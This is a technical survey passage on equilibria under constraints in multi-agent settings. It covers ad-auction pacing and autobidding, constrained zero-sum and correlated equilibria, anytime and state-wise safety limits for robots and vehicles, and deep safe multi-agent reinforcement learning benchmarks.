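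Under first-price auctions, the example above has only one equilibrium. A and B each bid about 0.67% of their values, win their favourite ad for 0.67 and pay 0.33 for half of ad 3. C bids its full value of 100 for ad 4, and the platform earns 102.

But this equilibrium is a weaker concept. C pays 100 for an ad on which nobody else bids more than 0.67, because under the definition a bidder with money left must bid its full value, and C can just afford to. A could bid 0.01 for ad 1 and 0.67 for ad 3, and win both within its budget. Chen, Kroer and Kumar note that bidders in a first-price pacing equilibrium are not playing best responses, and that the equilibrium describes a market in which supply meets demand. The convex program therefore solves a different problem from the one that is PPAD-complete with second prices.

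It is still a useful model of software that only scales bids up and down. Google's ad exchange switched to first prices in 2019. *Computing Multi-Slot First-Price Pacing Equilibria at Scale via Entropic Smoothing* (2026) extends the program to auctions that sell several ad slots at once.

### Limits on the return

Many advertisers now set a return-on-spend limit, also called a return-on-investment limit, which requires a minimum value per dollar spent. They usually want to win as much value as possible, however much of their budget this uses. Suppose an advertiser's total value must be at least its total payment. If it wins an ad worth 10 for 4, the surplus of 6 lets it pay 11 for another ad worth 5. To win both, it must bid at least 2.2 times its values.

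An advertiser with both limits needs two Lagrange multipliers, λ_R for the return and λ_B for the budget. An ad of value v at price p is then worth v + λ_R(v − p) − λ_B p, so the advertiser should bid

v(1 + λ_R)/(λ_R + λ_B).

With λ_R = 1, the bidder bids twice its value when λ_B = 0 and exactly its value when λ_B = 1. Aggarwal and colleagues report that running separate control systems for the two limits can perform badly and break the limits, but that a little coordination between the systems fixes this.

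Return limits also make an exact equilibrium harder to compute. With budgets alone, if the values and budgets are rational numbers, there is always an exact equilibrium that is rational too. With return limits, there are auctions where every equilibrium involves irrational numbers. Shimizu proved that finding an exact equilibrium is then FIXP-complete, which makes it as hard as finding an exact Nash equilibrium of a three-player game. Hansen, Li and Nie (2026), in *Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping*, had shown that finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete for shopping ads under either kind of limit.

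### Bidders that never settle

*Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (Leme, Piliouras and colleagues, 2024) studies bidders with return limits. Each bidder raises its bids while the value it wins exceeds its payments and lowers them otherwise. Two bidders can have two stable equilibria, and their starting bids determine which one they reach. When there are three bidders, the bids can cycle forever even if an equilibrium exists.

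In *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions*, Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026) proved that suitably designed auctions can imitate a broad class of physical systems as closely as desired, including Chua's circuit, a simple electronic circuit known for chaotic behaviour. In their simulation of the circuit, a small error in the bids grew tenfold about every 16 units of time, which makes long-term prediction practically impossible. Their evidence that the imitation itself is chaotic is numerical. They also proved that when bidders update in separate rounds, chaos can occur with only two bidders and two ads, but only if the steps are large enough.

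Bidders can still meet the return limit on average, for the same reason as in the Lagrangian method. If a bidder's scaling factor stays between 0 and M, the bidder's average shortfall over a period of length T is at most M/T, however erratic the bids are.

Gaitonde and colleagues showed that the market as a whole can also do reasonably well even if bidding never settles. They measure liquid welfare, which counts the value each advertiser wins, up to its budget. If all bidders use the pacing rule above, expected liquid welfare is at least half the highest possible, minus an error that becomes negligible over many auctions. This is roughly because an advertiser with a positive multiplier is spending close to its target, and one with a multiplier of zero bids its full value, so whoever outbids it pays at least that much. The result covers first-price and second-price auctions, and *Autobidders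 with Budget and ROI Constraints* (2023) extends it to bidders that also require a minimum return on their spending. The result doesn't guarantee revenue for the platform. In the example with three bidders, liquid welfare is 102 in both second-price equilibria, but revenue is 102 in one and 3 in the other.

### From auctions to Markov games

Pacing shows that, at scale, agents with their own constraints can each adjust their own multiplier without exchanging messages. But pacing games can have several equilibria, cycles and intractable cases even though their environment doesn't change, and these problems carry over to multi-agent reinforcement learning.

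Advertisers have an easier task than most agents in a Markov game. In the standard auction model, winning an ad slot doesn't affect which users arrive next, and the advertiser learns the cost immediately. In a second-price auction, its best response is therefore a single number. A self-driving car's actions affect the situations it meets later, so it has to solve a full reinforcement learning problem for each value of its constraint multiplier.

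A spending limit is also unusually convenient to work with. An advertiser can always stop spending by bidding zero, so strict feasibility holds whatever its rivals do. It can also offset high spending in the morning by spending less in the afternoon. As earlier sections explained, a limit on collisions has neither advantage.

The platform chooses the payment rule, which determines how each bidder's cost depends on the others' bids. It often runs the bidding software too, so it can choose the starting multipliers. Designers of other multi-agent systems may be able to change the rules, for instance by putting a traffic light at a crossing, but they cannot change the physical effects of a collision.

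## Two easier targets: zero-sum games and correlated equilibria

An auction platform can change its payment rule to make equilibria easier to compute. When nobody can change the rules, researchers can still study a narrower class of games, such as zero-sum games, in which two opponents have exactly opposite interests. They can also settle for a weaker kind of equilibrium, such as the correlated equilibrium. Each change restores some of the convexity that is missing when agents act independently.

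### Two opponents with one budget

Equilibria are much easier to compute in ordinary zero-sum games than in general games, and each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium. Ding and colleagues add a shared constraint to such a game. The game runs for T episodes of L steps each, and each player has its own state, which only its own actions affect. Player 1 tries to minimize the total reward and player 2 tries to maximize it, while their combined expected cost per episode must not exceed a budget d.

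Let ρ_1 and ρ_2 be the players' occupancy measures. The expected reward in an episode is

Σ ρ_1(s_1, a_1) ρ_2(s_2, a_2) r(s_1, s_2, a_1, a_2),

where the sum covers states and actions that can occur at the same step. The limit is

Σ ρ_1(s_1, a_1) c_1(s_1, a_1) + Σ ρ_2(s_2, a_2) c_2(s_2, a_2) ≤ d.

The reward is linear in each player's occupancy measure when the other's is fixed. A constrained Nash equilibrium is a saddle point of the reward. Under the shared reading of the constraint, this means that player 1 cannot lower the reward, and player 2 cannot raise it, by a change that keeps the combined cost within the budget.

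Two assumptions make the permitted set convex. First, the players' states evolve separately, so each player chooses from a fixed convex set of occupancy measures. Second, the cost is a sum of one part from each player, so the limit is linear and the average of two permitted pairs is also permitted. The crossing game violates the second assumption because its collision risk is the product pq. The model therefore suits a shared limit on energy or bandwidth, but not a limit on collisions.

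The model also requires only that some joint policy keeps the combined cost strictly below the budget, which is weaker than the usual strict feasibility condition.

### Charging both opponents

The usual Lagrangian would not work here. If we add λ times the excess cost to the reward, player 1 has a reason to save, because it wants the total to be small. But player 2 wants the total to be large, so it would gain by overspending. Ding and colleagues instead charge each player for its own cost. At price λ, the players compete over

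reward + λ × (player 1's cost) − λ × (player 2's cost).

Now both have a reason to save, and the game is still zero-sum.

After each episode, the algorithm makes three updates:

1. It scores each player's actions by their reward against the opponent's latest policy, adjusted for the priced cost.
2. It shifts each player's occupancy measure towards the actions with better scores, with a penalty for large changes. This is called mirror descent. In a one-step game, it multiplies each action's probability by an exponential of its score and rescales. If two actions are equally likely and one scores 0.1 higher (after multiplying by the step size), its probability rises from 50% to 52.5%.
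3. It updates λ as in the two-step method, using the players' combined cost and a step size of 1.

The players do not know in advance how their states evolve, so the algorithm estimates this from past visits and searches over all occupancy measures consistent with the estimates and their margins of error. Each player's update uses the other's estimated occupancy measure, so the players must share information or let one program run both sides.

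Rewards may change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, but costs may only vary randomly around fixed averages. Ding and colleagues cite a 2009 result that no algorithm can keep both regret and constraint violation growing more slowly than T if the constraints also change arbitrarily.

They proved that, with high probability, the regret and the total violation are both at most of the order of

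(|S_1| + |S_2|) · L · √(T(|A_1| + |A_2|)),

leaving out logarithms. If each player has ten states and two actions and an episode lasts five steps, this is 200√T. The average per episode then falls below 0.1 after about four million episodes. The main paper reports no experiment.

### What regret means when the budget is shared

The violation is the total excess over all episodes, so cheap episodes offset expensive ones. The regret compares the players' policies with an equilibrium (ρ_1*, ρ_2*), chosen in hindsight:

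regret = Σ_t [ r_t(ρ_1^t, ρ_2*) − r_t(ρ_1*, ρ_2^t) ].

The first term is how player 1's actual policy would do against the equilibrium opponent, and the second is the same for player 2. In an ordinary zero-sum game with a fixed reward, the difference is never negative, because neither player can beat an equilibrium opponent. With a shared budget, it can be negative, because a player may do better by using more of the budget than the equilibrium opponent leaves it.

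A small game shows the effect on the guarantee. Player 1 uses a shared resource with probability x, and player 2 uses it with probability y. The reward is y − x, and the limit is x + y ≤ 1. Every pair with x + y = 1 is an equilibrium, and the reward at these equilibria ranges from −1 to 1. The game therefore has no single value, and a player who claims the whole budget first gets their best outcome.

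In this game, the regret is T minus the total use of the resource, whichever equilibrium we compare with. Suppose both players use the resource in odd episodes and skip it in even ones. After any even number of episodes, the regret and the violation are both zero, although the players are never at an equilibrium.

This measure of regret can be uninformative even without a limit. In rock-paper-scissors, every strategy earns zero on average against an equilibrium opponent, so the regret is zero even if both players choose rock forever.

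The proof seems to support a stronger result than the theorem states. It requires only that the comparison pair stay within the budget, so the same bound should hold against every permitted pair. With a fixed reward, this would make the players' average occupancy measures an approximate constrained Nash equilibrium. In the resource game, for example, the averages are x = y = 1/2, which is an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, comparing with "always paper" would show that players who always choose rock could do better.

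Ding and colleagues note that their approach extends to limits on each player's own cost and to games where one player controls the state. But most of the games in earlier sections are not zero-sum. Both drivers lose in a collision, and households that share a grid can all gain from a lower price. Someone also has to enforce the shared limit, as at the crossing.

### Following a common signal

Correlated equilibria apply to games with any mixture of shared and conflicting interests. A referee draws a joint action from a known plan and privately recommends to each agent its own part. The agent may obey or deviate. A deviation is a rule that gives the agent's probability of taking each action after each recommendation.

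A constrained correlated equilibrium is a plan that meets every constraint and under which no agent can gain from a permitted deviation. In a Markov game, a deviation could also depend on the full history. Ni and colleagues proved that when the plan depends only on the current state and time step, it is enough to check deviations that depend on the state, the time step, and the recommendation. This contradicts an earlier conjecture that such a check would give a weaker equilibrium.

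The signal helps because the referee can toss a coin to choose between two plans, which makes their average a plan too. The plans' occupancy measures therefore form a convex set, and limits on expected costs are linear over it. Independent agents can't share a coin toss, which is why Alatur and colleagues found a duality gap. Correlation also helps in games with continuous states, where an exact stationary equilibrium may not exist. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak obtain a weak form of correlated equilibrium for these games as the limit of approximate equilibria.

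At the crossing, suppose both drivers must keep the collision risk at or below 0.1. A referee could use this plan:

| Recommendation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Only driver 1 goes | 45% |
| Only driver 2 goes | 45% |
| Both go | 10% |

Each driver goes 55% of the time, compared with 32% at the even split for independent drivers, at the same collision risk. Neither can gain by deviating. When driver 1 hears "wait", it knows that driver 2 is going, so each extra Go would cause a collision. To keep the overall collision risk from rising, driver 1 would have to wait sometimes when it hears "go". The collision risk in those cases is only 10/55, or about 18%, so it would have to give up more than five Gos for each one it gained.

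If the limit is zero, the plan works like a traffic light, with each driver going alone half the time. Independent drivers could meet that limit only if one of them never went.

### The signal cannot make everyone yield

The traffic light example depends on reading the constraint as shared. Suppose instead that each driver has its own constraint, and driver 2 tolerates a collision risk of 0.3. Under the plan above, driver 2 could ignore 44% of its "wait" recommendations. It would then go 75% of the time and face a risk of exactly 0.3.

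No other plan avoids this problem. Any permitted plan has a risk of at most 0.1, which leaves driver 2 room to go more often. Only a plan in which driver 2 always goes can therefore be an equilibrium, and driver 1 then goes 10% of the time, as in the Nash equilibrium. The signal doesn't help driver 1 unless some rule also stops driver 2 from breaking driver 1's limit.

Researchers have been inconsistent about whether a permitted deviation must satisfy everyone's limits or only the deviating player's. *Constrained Phi-Equilibria* corrects its conference version, which defined permitted deviations by everyone's limits but used only the deviating player's in its results. In their 2022 paper *Finding Correlated Equilibrium of Constrained Markov Game*, Chen, Ma and Zhou also define deviations by everyone's limits, but the optimisation problem they solve uses only the deviating player's. An equilibrium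 computed using only the deviating player's limits satisfies both definitions.

Boufous, El-Azouzi and colleagues (2023) study constrained correlated equilibria in static games and point out that an ordinary correlated equilibrium that meets the limits is also a constrained one, because limits only remove deviations. The conditions for an ordinary correlated equilibrium are linear, so in a one-shot game a linear program can find one that meets the limits whenever one exists. The shared coin toss that earns 3.5 in the two-by-two game is such an equilibrium. The crossing has no such equilibrium, because without limits both drivers always go.

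### Prices with a referee

The early method in *Learning Stationary Correlated Equilibria in Constrained General-Sum Stochastic Games* has each agent assume that the others obey the referee. The agent then faces a CMDP whose state includes the recommendation it has just received. The agents learn at three speeds:

- Fastest, they adjust their actions. The more an agent regrets not having used another action, the more likely it is to switch to it.
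- More slowly, they update their estimates of future value.
- Slowest of all, each agent updates its Lagrange multiplier.

Each agent needs to see the others' actions but not their rewards. The paper proves convergence only as time goes to infinity, gives no rate, and tests the method on a simulated wireless network. A fast rate for every game would be surprising, since even a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard to compute. Chen and colleagues also object that the paper defines equilibrium in the priced game, where neither the plan nor the deviations have to meet the limits.

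Their own method is for games with a fixed number of steps H and plans that may depend on the history. It uses the same loop as *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Constrained Markov Games*, but in each round it looks for a correlated equilibrium, instead of a Nash equilibrium, of the game with multiplier-weighted constraint terms added to the rewards. Each multiplier is also capped at a value that depends on the margin in the strict feasibility condition. After T rounds, the method returns the plan from a randomly chosen round.

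The inner step is easier because efficient algorithms can compute unconstrained correlated equilibria when policies may depend on time. Chen and colleagues use V-learning, in which each agent estimates the value of each state rather than of each joint action.

They also proved that strong duality holds for each agent's best deviation from a given plan. It holds because the probabilities of whole runs that the agent can produce by deviating form a convex set, and rewards and costs are linear in those probabilities. This result is weaker than strong duality for the whole game, but it is enough for the equilibrium condition.

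According to their theorem, the expected gain from deviating and the expected violation both shrink in proportion to 1/√T, apart from the error of the inner step. The number of samples needed is of the order of

H⁹ |S| A² / ε⁴,

where A is the largest number of actions that any agent has. V-learning without limits needs H⁵ |S| A² / ε². The extra factor of H⁴/ε² is the number of price updates. With six steps and ε = 0.1, it is about 130,000. The paper reports no experiment.

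### An equilibrium only on average

Both the bound on the violation and Feng and colleagues' bound fail in Go or Wait. If we raise the budget to 1/2, the agent ends up alternating between always going and always waiting, so the expected excess in a randomly drawn round stays near 1/4 no matter how long the run is.

The bound on the expected gain is correct here but uninformative. An agent that always waits could gain 1/2 by going half the time, while an agent that always goes would lose 1/2 by returning to its limit. The average gain is zero, even though neither policy is an equilibrium.

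A referee, unlike independent agents, can keep all the plans and draw a new one for each episode. In this example, the agent would go half the time and earn the best permitted reward. This always works in games without limits, because the average of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium. *Constrained Phi-Equilibria* shows that it can fail when there are limits.

In the paper's example, with descriptive names for the actions, player 1 chooses Risky or Safe and always earns nothing. Player 2 chooses Go or Wait and earns 1 only if it goes when player 1 chooses Risky. Both players have the same cost, whose average must not exceed 0:

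| | Go | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 1 | −1/2 |
| Safe | −1 | −1 |

In one equilibrium, player 1 chooses Risky and player 2 goes a third of the time. The average cost is then exactly 0, so player 2 cannot go more often. In another, player 1 chooses Safe and player 2 waits, since it has nothing to gain by going. If the referee picks one of these plans by tossing a coin, player 2 earns 1/6 on average. But it could earn 1/2 by always going, and the average cost would still be 0 because the margin from the Safe episodes offsets the extra risk in the others.

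Averaging is safer if the multipliers stay nearly constant over the averaged rounds. A deviation that increases reward must then also increase cost in proportion, and the cost limit leaves almost no room for that. The trouble arises when the multipliers differ widely between rounds, as they can between the two equilibria in this example.

Chen and colleagues describe constrained correlated equilibria as computable in polynomial time, which appears to contradict two other papers. *Constrained Phi-Equilibria* lists the question as open for one-shot games, and the 2025 paper by Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues proves that the problem is PPAD-complete under own constraints. The algorithm is consistent with that proof because its guarantee applies to averages over many plans, and it does not produce a single equilibrium plan.

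### When correlated equilibria are easy to find

Finding a good equilibrium is harder still. *Constrained Phi-Equilibria* proves that it is NP-hard to find even an approximate equilibrium that achieves any fixed fraction of the best possible value, where value could be the players' total reward. The games in the proof give both players the same costs and limits, so the problem remains NP-hard under a shared constraint.

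The problem becomes manageable when each player has few limits. For a fixed set of multipliers, the equilibrium conditions are linear in the plan, so the paper's algorithm tries every combination of multipliers on a grid, solves a linear program for each, and keeps the best result. Suppose two players have one limit each, costs lie between −1 and 1, and each player can always meet its limit with a margin of 0.1. An accuracy of 0.1 then requires 101 grid values per player, or about 10,000 combinations. With three limits each, there are about 21 trillion combinations. The paper also gives a polynomial-time algorithm for any number of limits when the number of actions and the accuracy are fixed.

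The easiest case is when the other players' actions don't affect which deviations a player is permitted to make. A limit on a player's own energy use has this property if the player must decide whether to follow the plan before receiving a recommendation. Because the set of permitted deviations is fixed, the equilibria again form a convex set, and a linear program finds the best one. The players can also learn an equilibrium without a referee if each uses a no-regret algorithm restricted to permitted deviations. After T rounds, the average of their joint play is an equilibrium to within an error of order 1/√T.

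If the players want to keep using that average after they stop learning, they need a common signal they can receive, from a sender they trust to draw from the agreed plan. Drivers trust traffic lights in this way, but competing firms may have no such sender, and letting one recommend their prices or output could amount to a cartel.

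## Robots and vehicles: limits that hold at every step

People who build cars and robots usually want a limit that holds on every run. A limit of 0.1 on the expected number of collisions still lets two cars collide in one crossing out of ten, as happened under the referee's plan with a 10% chance of "both go". The Lagrangian method only keeps the long-run average within the limit.

Researchers have studied two stricter kinds of limit. An anytime constraint gives each agent a budget that its running total of costs must never exceed. A state-wise constraint forbids certain states at every step, such as two cars being in the same place.

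### A budget that no run may exceed

McMahan (2025), in *Anytime-Constrained Equilibria in Polynomial Time*, extends anytime constraints from one agent to several. The game lasts H steps. A joint policy is permitted if, with probability 1,

c_i,1 + … + c_i,h ≤ B_i for every agent i and every step h,

where c_i,t is agent i's cost at step t and B_i is its budget. Costs can be negative, for instance when a robot recharges, so a run could overspend early and still end within budget. The condition rules that out.

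Memory matters here, unlike in a CMDP, because an action that an agent can afford early on may be too expensive later.

At an anytime-constrained equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its policy in a way that keeps every agent within budget. This definition treats the constraints as shared, although each agent has its own budget.

McMahan's algorithm converts the game into one without budgets:

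1. It adds all the agents' running totals to the state.
2. It finds the safe joint actions in each state. A joint action is safe if, whatever happens next, the agents can still finish the game within budget. An action that might lead to a dead end is therefore unsafe, even if it costs nothing now.
3. It deletes the unsafe joint actions and solves the remaining game backwards from the last step.

The deletions can link the agents' choices. If two drivers have no collision budget left, the algorithm deletes "both go" but keeps the other combinations, so driver 1 may go only if driver 2 waits. For each state, the algorithm therefore uses a linear program to find a joint plan that gives deleted actions zero probability. It ignores any deviation that might lead to a deleted action. The result is a correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium, so the agents need a common signal.

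Such an equilibrium exists whenever the agents have a permitted joint policy, even if none leaves slack in the constraints. The paper also states that a Nash equilibrium exists whenever independent agents have a permitted joint policy, but the following game is a counterexample. Two robots each pick 1, 2 or 3, and 1 counts as the number after 3. Robot 1 gets a reward of 1 if the numbers match, and robot 2 gets a reward of 1 if it picks the number after robot 1's. They collide if robot 2 picks the number before robot 1's, and no collisions are allowed.

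If both robots randomised independently, some combination of their numbers would cause a collision, so at least one robot must pick a fixed number. The other then has only one best permitted reply, so its number is fixed too. But if the numbers match, robot 2 gains by moving one ahead, and if robot 2 is one ahead, robot 1 gains by catching up. Both moves are safe, so there is no Nash equilibrium. There is an equilibrium if a referee picks at random among the six safe pairs and recommends a number to each robot, because a robot that ignores its recommendation risks a collision.

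### Hard to satisfy exactly, easier with rounding

McMahan shows that even deciding whether a permitted policy exists is NP-hard, including for two-player zero-sum games with one state, two joint actions and fixed whole-number costs. Suppose a job of known size arrives at each step, and the players must charge it to one player's budget or the other's. If each budget is half the total size, a permitted policy exists only if the jobs can be divided into two groups of equal total size, and deciding whether they can is NP-hard.

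The exact algorithm's running time depends mainly on how many combinations of the agents' cumulative costs can occur. If the cost at each step is 0 or 1 and the game lasts 100 steps, each agent's total has 101 possible values. Two agents have about 10,000 combinations, but five have about 10 billion. The algorithm is therefore practical when there are few agents and their costs need few digits.

For finer costs, McMahan rounds each cost down to a multiple of a small number ℓ, so the true total over H steps exceeds the rounded total by at most Hℓ. With 100 steps and ℓ = 0.001, no run goes more than 0.1 over budget. For a fixed number of agents, the running time is polynomial in the size of the game and in 1/ℓ, as long as the largest cost is not vastly greater than the budget.

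Rounding down can add permitted policies but never removes any. So at an equilibrium of the rounded game, no agent can gain by switching to a policy that meets the true budgets, and if the rounded game has no permitted policy, neither does the original. Collision counts are already whole numbers, so a limit on collisions needs no rounding.

### States from which the agents can stay safe

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) studies a team of agents with one shared reward. The team must keep h(x) ≥ 0 in every state x it visits, where h might be the distance to the nearest obstacle. Agents can meet this limit now and still be unable to avoid breaking it later, like a car two metres from a wall that is going too fast to stop. The paper therefore looks for a controlled invariant set, which is a set of states that the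 agents can stay inside forever without breaking the limit.

To find such a set, they use a safety value function. If the agents start in state x and follow a given joint policy, they pass through states x_0 = x, x_1, x_2 and so on. The safety value V_h(x) is the lowest value (strictly, the infimum) of

γ_h^(t+1) h(x_t)

over all steps t, where γ_h is a discount factor between 0 and 1. It is negative exactly when the policy breaks the limit at some point.

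Suppose a car travels 3 metres per step and can slow down by 1 metre per step before each move. If it starts 5 metres from a wall and brakes, its distance goes from 5 to 3 to 2, where it stops safely. If it starts 2 metres away, the distance goes from 2 to 0 to −1, so it crashes. With γ_h = 0.9, the safety value of that starting state is 0.9³ × (−1), or about −0.73.

The function can be computed one step at a time, because V_h(x) = γ_h min(h(x), V_h(x')), where x' is the next state. Li and Azizan improve the joint policy by letting the agents take turns choosing the action with the highest safety value. For ten agents with five actions each, this means checking 50 options per state instead of nearly ten million.

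However, the agents can mistake safe states for unsafe ones. Suppose two robots are carrying a table towards a pillar. If both step left, they clear it, but if only one or neither does, the table hits the pillar. When both start by walking straight on, neither robot can improve safety alone, so the method wrongly classifies the state as unsafe.

### Two policies for each agent

Li and Azizan's full algorithm, multi-agent dual policy iteration, gives each agent a safety policy, which ignores rewards, and a task policy, which pursues them. Each round goes as follows:

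1. The agents improve their safety policies in turn.
2. They find the set of states from which the joint safety policy never breaks the limit.
3. Outside this set, each task policy copies the safety policy.
4. Inside the set, the agents take turns improving their task policies. Each picks the action with the best total of present and future reward, but considers only actions that keep the team inside the set, given the others' current choices.

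An agent always has at least one such action in step 4. The safe set never shrinks, and every earlier change kept the team inside it, so the agent can keep its current action. In states just added to the set, the agent can use the action from its safety policy.

For games with finitely many states and actions, Li and Azizan proved that the algorithm converges to a generalized Nash equilibrium. In this equilibrium, which matches the shared reading, no agent can raise the team's reward by changing its own policy while keeping the team in the safe set. The equilibrium reached depends on the starting policies and the order of the turns, and it may not be the best the team could do.

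The proof resembles the one for best-response dynamics. The safety values never fall, and neither does the reward inside the safe set, so both must converge. The algorithm does not need a permitted starting policy, because the safety policies provide one wherever they find a safe set. The agents don't need to randomise, since the limit restricts actions in each state instead of an average over states.

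However, the proof relies on every agent having the same reward. With different rewards, the agents might cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Li and Azizan extend the method to random environments by treating an action as safe only if every possible next state is safe. This condition is so strict that a car has no safe action if everything it could do carries even a tiny chance of skidding into a wall.

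### Deep learning on simulated robots

Tables of states are impractical for a robot with many joints, so researchers use neural networks instead. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) introduced two methods that later work often uses for comparison. Both are for teams with a shared reward and limits on each agent's own expected costs.

MACPO extends constrained policy optimisation, a single-agent method that keeps each new policy close to the last, to multiple agents. The agents update in random order, each accounting for the changes earlier agents have made. Each agent looks for a policy that raises the team's reward while keeping its own estimated costs within their limits. It may change its policy only slightly in each update, because its actions can also raise the other agents' costs by changing the state.

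If the calculations are exact and the starting policies meet the cost limits, the reward never falls from one update to the next and every expected cost stays within its limit. The neural-network version uses approximations, so an update can still break a limit. When that happens, the agent takes a step aimed only at reducing cost.

MAPPO-Lagrangian replaces MACPO's strict check with a Lagrange multiplier for each limit. It is simpler and needs less computation, but *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that MAPPO-Lagrangian does not guarantee hard constraints. MACPO's guarantee also covers only expected costs.

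Gu and colleagues also built two sets of tests. In one, several agents each control some of the joints of a simulated robot, which must move without hitting obstacles. In the other, agents control robot arms that put a peg in a hole. Over five random seeds, both methods quickly brought costs to zero or almost zero, even when they started from unsafe policies, while three methods that don't enforce limits exceeded them by a lot. Enforcing the limits did reduce reward somewhat, since neither method earned more than HAPPO, one of the three methods without limits, on any task.

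Li and Azizan's neural-network method, MADAC, did better than both in later tests with different limits. They used three simulated robots, each with its joints divided between agents in two ways:

| Robot | Agents | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2 or 3 | torso angle between −0.3 and 0.3, speed at most 2.5 |
| Walker2D | 2 or 3 | torso height between 1.0 and 1.8, speed at most 1.5 |
| Ant | 2 or 4 | torso height between 0.2 and 1.0, no tipping over, no contact with walls |

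Across five seeds, MADAC earned much more reward than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, and its violations were as low or lower. On the Ant tasks it earned about as much as HASAC, which doesn't enforce the limits and violated them heavily. MAPPO-Lagrangian was about as safe as MADAC on HalfCheetah but less safe on the other two robots. MACPO had difficulty eliminating violations even on HalfCheetah, despite its good results in 2021.

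Li and Azizan acknowledge that the convergence theorem does not apply to MADAC. MADAC replaces the list of safe actions with a Lagrange multiplier, and early in training on HalfCheetah it heavily violated the speed limit. Its safety test is also sensitive to small errors. Under the formula above, every safe state has a value of exactly 0, because discounting shrinks the positive terms towards zero. A network that estimates −0.01 for a safe state would classify it as unsafe.

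Other researchers add (1 − γ_h)h(x) to the formula, which usually gives safe states a positive value. But the added term can also give a positive value to a state from which a violation is certain. With γ_h = 0.9, if h is 10 now and −1 at every later step, the value is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1.

### Newer methods for teams

*SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) limits the worst violation in each episode, averaged over episodes. A later violation counts only if it is worse than every earlier one in the same episode. If a payload cuts 2 centimetres into an obstacle's safety margin, that counts as a violation of 2 centimetres, and repeating it later in the episode adds nothing. The limit therefore controls how severe violations are, but not how often they happen. The method also estimates each agent's influence on the violation and adjusts that agent's penalty accordingly.

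SafeDiSTL safely completed 1.6 to 5.1 times as many payload deliveries as other constrained methods. It also improved the rate of safe success in a navigation task by 11.1% and let 50–68% more traffic through a simulated road network.

*Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) focuses on larger teams. Its method learns separate estimates of reward and safety for pairs of agents and combines them with a Lagrange multiplier when the agents act. In the paper's example, action A scores 10 for reward and −5 for safety, and action B scores 9 and −1. The agents choose A when the multiplier is 0, but B when it is 0.5, because A is then worth 7.5 and B is worth 8.5. Users can change the balance between reward and safety by adjusting the multiplier, without retraining.

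In navigation tasks with 3 to 10 agents, this gave better combinations of reward and safety than five other methods, including MAPPO-Lagrangian. The limits still apply to expected totals.

The paper also states that strict feasibility ensures strong duality when agents choose their actions independently. This is wrong, because the two-by-two game meets the paper's assumptions and has a duality gap of 0.41. The error may matter less in practice, because the agents exchange messages to choose a joint action at each step, so their choices are not independent.

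### A leader and a follower

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Bilevel Optimization in Autonomous Driving* (Zheng and Gu, 2024) uses a different solution, the Stackelberg equilibrium, for two cars with different rewards. One car, the leader, commits to a policy, and the other, the follower, chooses its best response within its own limit. The leader anticipates this response and picks the policy that works out best for itself within its own limit.

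A Stackelberg equilibrium can differ from a Nash equilibrium because the leader may want to break its commitment. Suppose the leader is on a main road and the follower wants to merge. The leader earns 1 for keeping its speed, plus 2 if the follower merges. The follower earns 1 for merging, but its safety limit allows this only if the leader makes room.

Under own constraints, the only Nash equilibrium is for the leader to keep its speed and the follower to wait, which earns them 1 and 0. If the leader can commit to making room, the follower merges and they earn 2 and 1. This is not a Nash equilibrium under own constraints, because once the follower has decided to merge, the leader could earn 3 by keeping its speed, which breaks only the follower's limit. A shared constraint would rule out that deviation, so making room and merging would be an equilibrium.

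Naming a leader can also determine which of several equilibria the agents reach. At the crossing with a shared limit of 0.1, the leader would always go and the follower would go 10% of the time.

Zheng and Gu developed one algorithm for discrete choices, such as changing lanes, and another for continuous steering and acceleration. In both, the follower knows the leader's action before choosing its own. In the first, the leader compares its possible actions by working out the follower's best reply to each. The second uses neural networks and a separate Lagrange multiplier for each car.

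The algorithms were tested in four simulated settings. In the first three, the first car to finish earned a bonus of 10 and the other earned 5, while a collision had a cost of 5.

| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Merging | No collisions after training, against about 10% for an earlier leader-follower method without limits |
| Roundabout | More reward and fewer collisions than the same earlier method |
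| Intersection | About the same reward as MACPO, and slightly safer |
| Racetrack | Several times the reward of the other methods |

The leader usually earned more reward than the follower. Zheng and Gu attribute part of the improvement on the racetrack to the follower knowing the leader's action, which lets it react faster. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian do not give agents this information, so the comparison with them doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the leader-follower solution itself.

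### Could any agent still gain?

Most of this evidence is about cooperation. The agents share one reward in all the deep-learning tests except Zheng and Gu's, and in many of these shared-reward tests the agents are parts of the same robot. Only the three driving tests with a finishing bonus give agents something to compete for. Each of the three has just two cars, and the choice of leader settles much of the conflict in advance.

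None of these five deep-learning studies reports how much an agent could gain if it alone changed its policy. They report reward and safety, which can be the same at an equilibrium and far from one. In the crossing example with own constraints, the total reward and the risk are the same whichever driver yields, but only one of the two outcomes is an equilibrium.

To check whether an agent could gain by changing only its own policy, researchers could freeze the other agents' policies and continue training that agent within its limits. Any increase in its reward would show that the agents had not reached an equilibrium. No increase would be weaker evidence that they had, because the training might miss a better policy. Alatur and colleagues did report the agents' possible gains, but in games small enough to compute best responses directly.

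## Dividing a shared limit among the agents

A shared limit usually leaves many equilibria, which differ in how much each agent gives way. At the crossing with a shared limit of 0.1, the equilibria are all the pairs (p, q) with pq = 0.1. A designer who cares how the drivers divide the burden needs a rule for choosing among these equilibria.

### Fixing the ratio of the multipliers

*Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* (Rosen, 1965) introduced a rule for dividing a shared limit among the agents. Each agent has its own Lagrange multiplier for the shared limit, and the designer fixes the ratios between the multipliers in advance. An equilibrium with those ratios is called a normalized equilibrium. Rosen proved that each choice of ratios gives exactly one normalized equilibrium if the set of permitted joint choices is convex and the payoffs satisfy a strong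 form of concavity.

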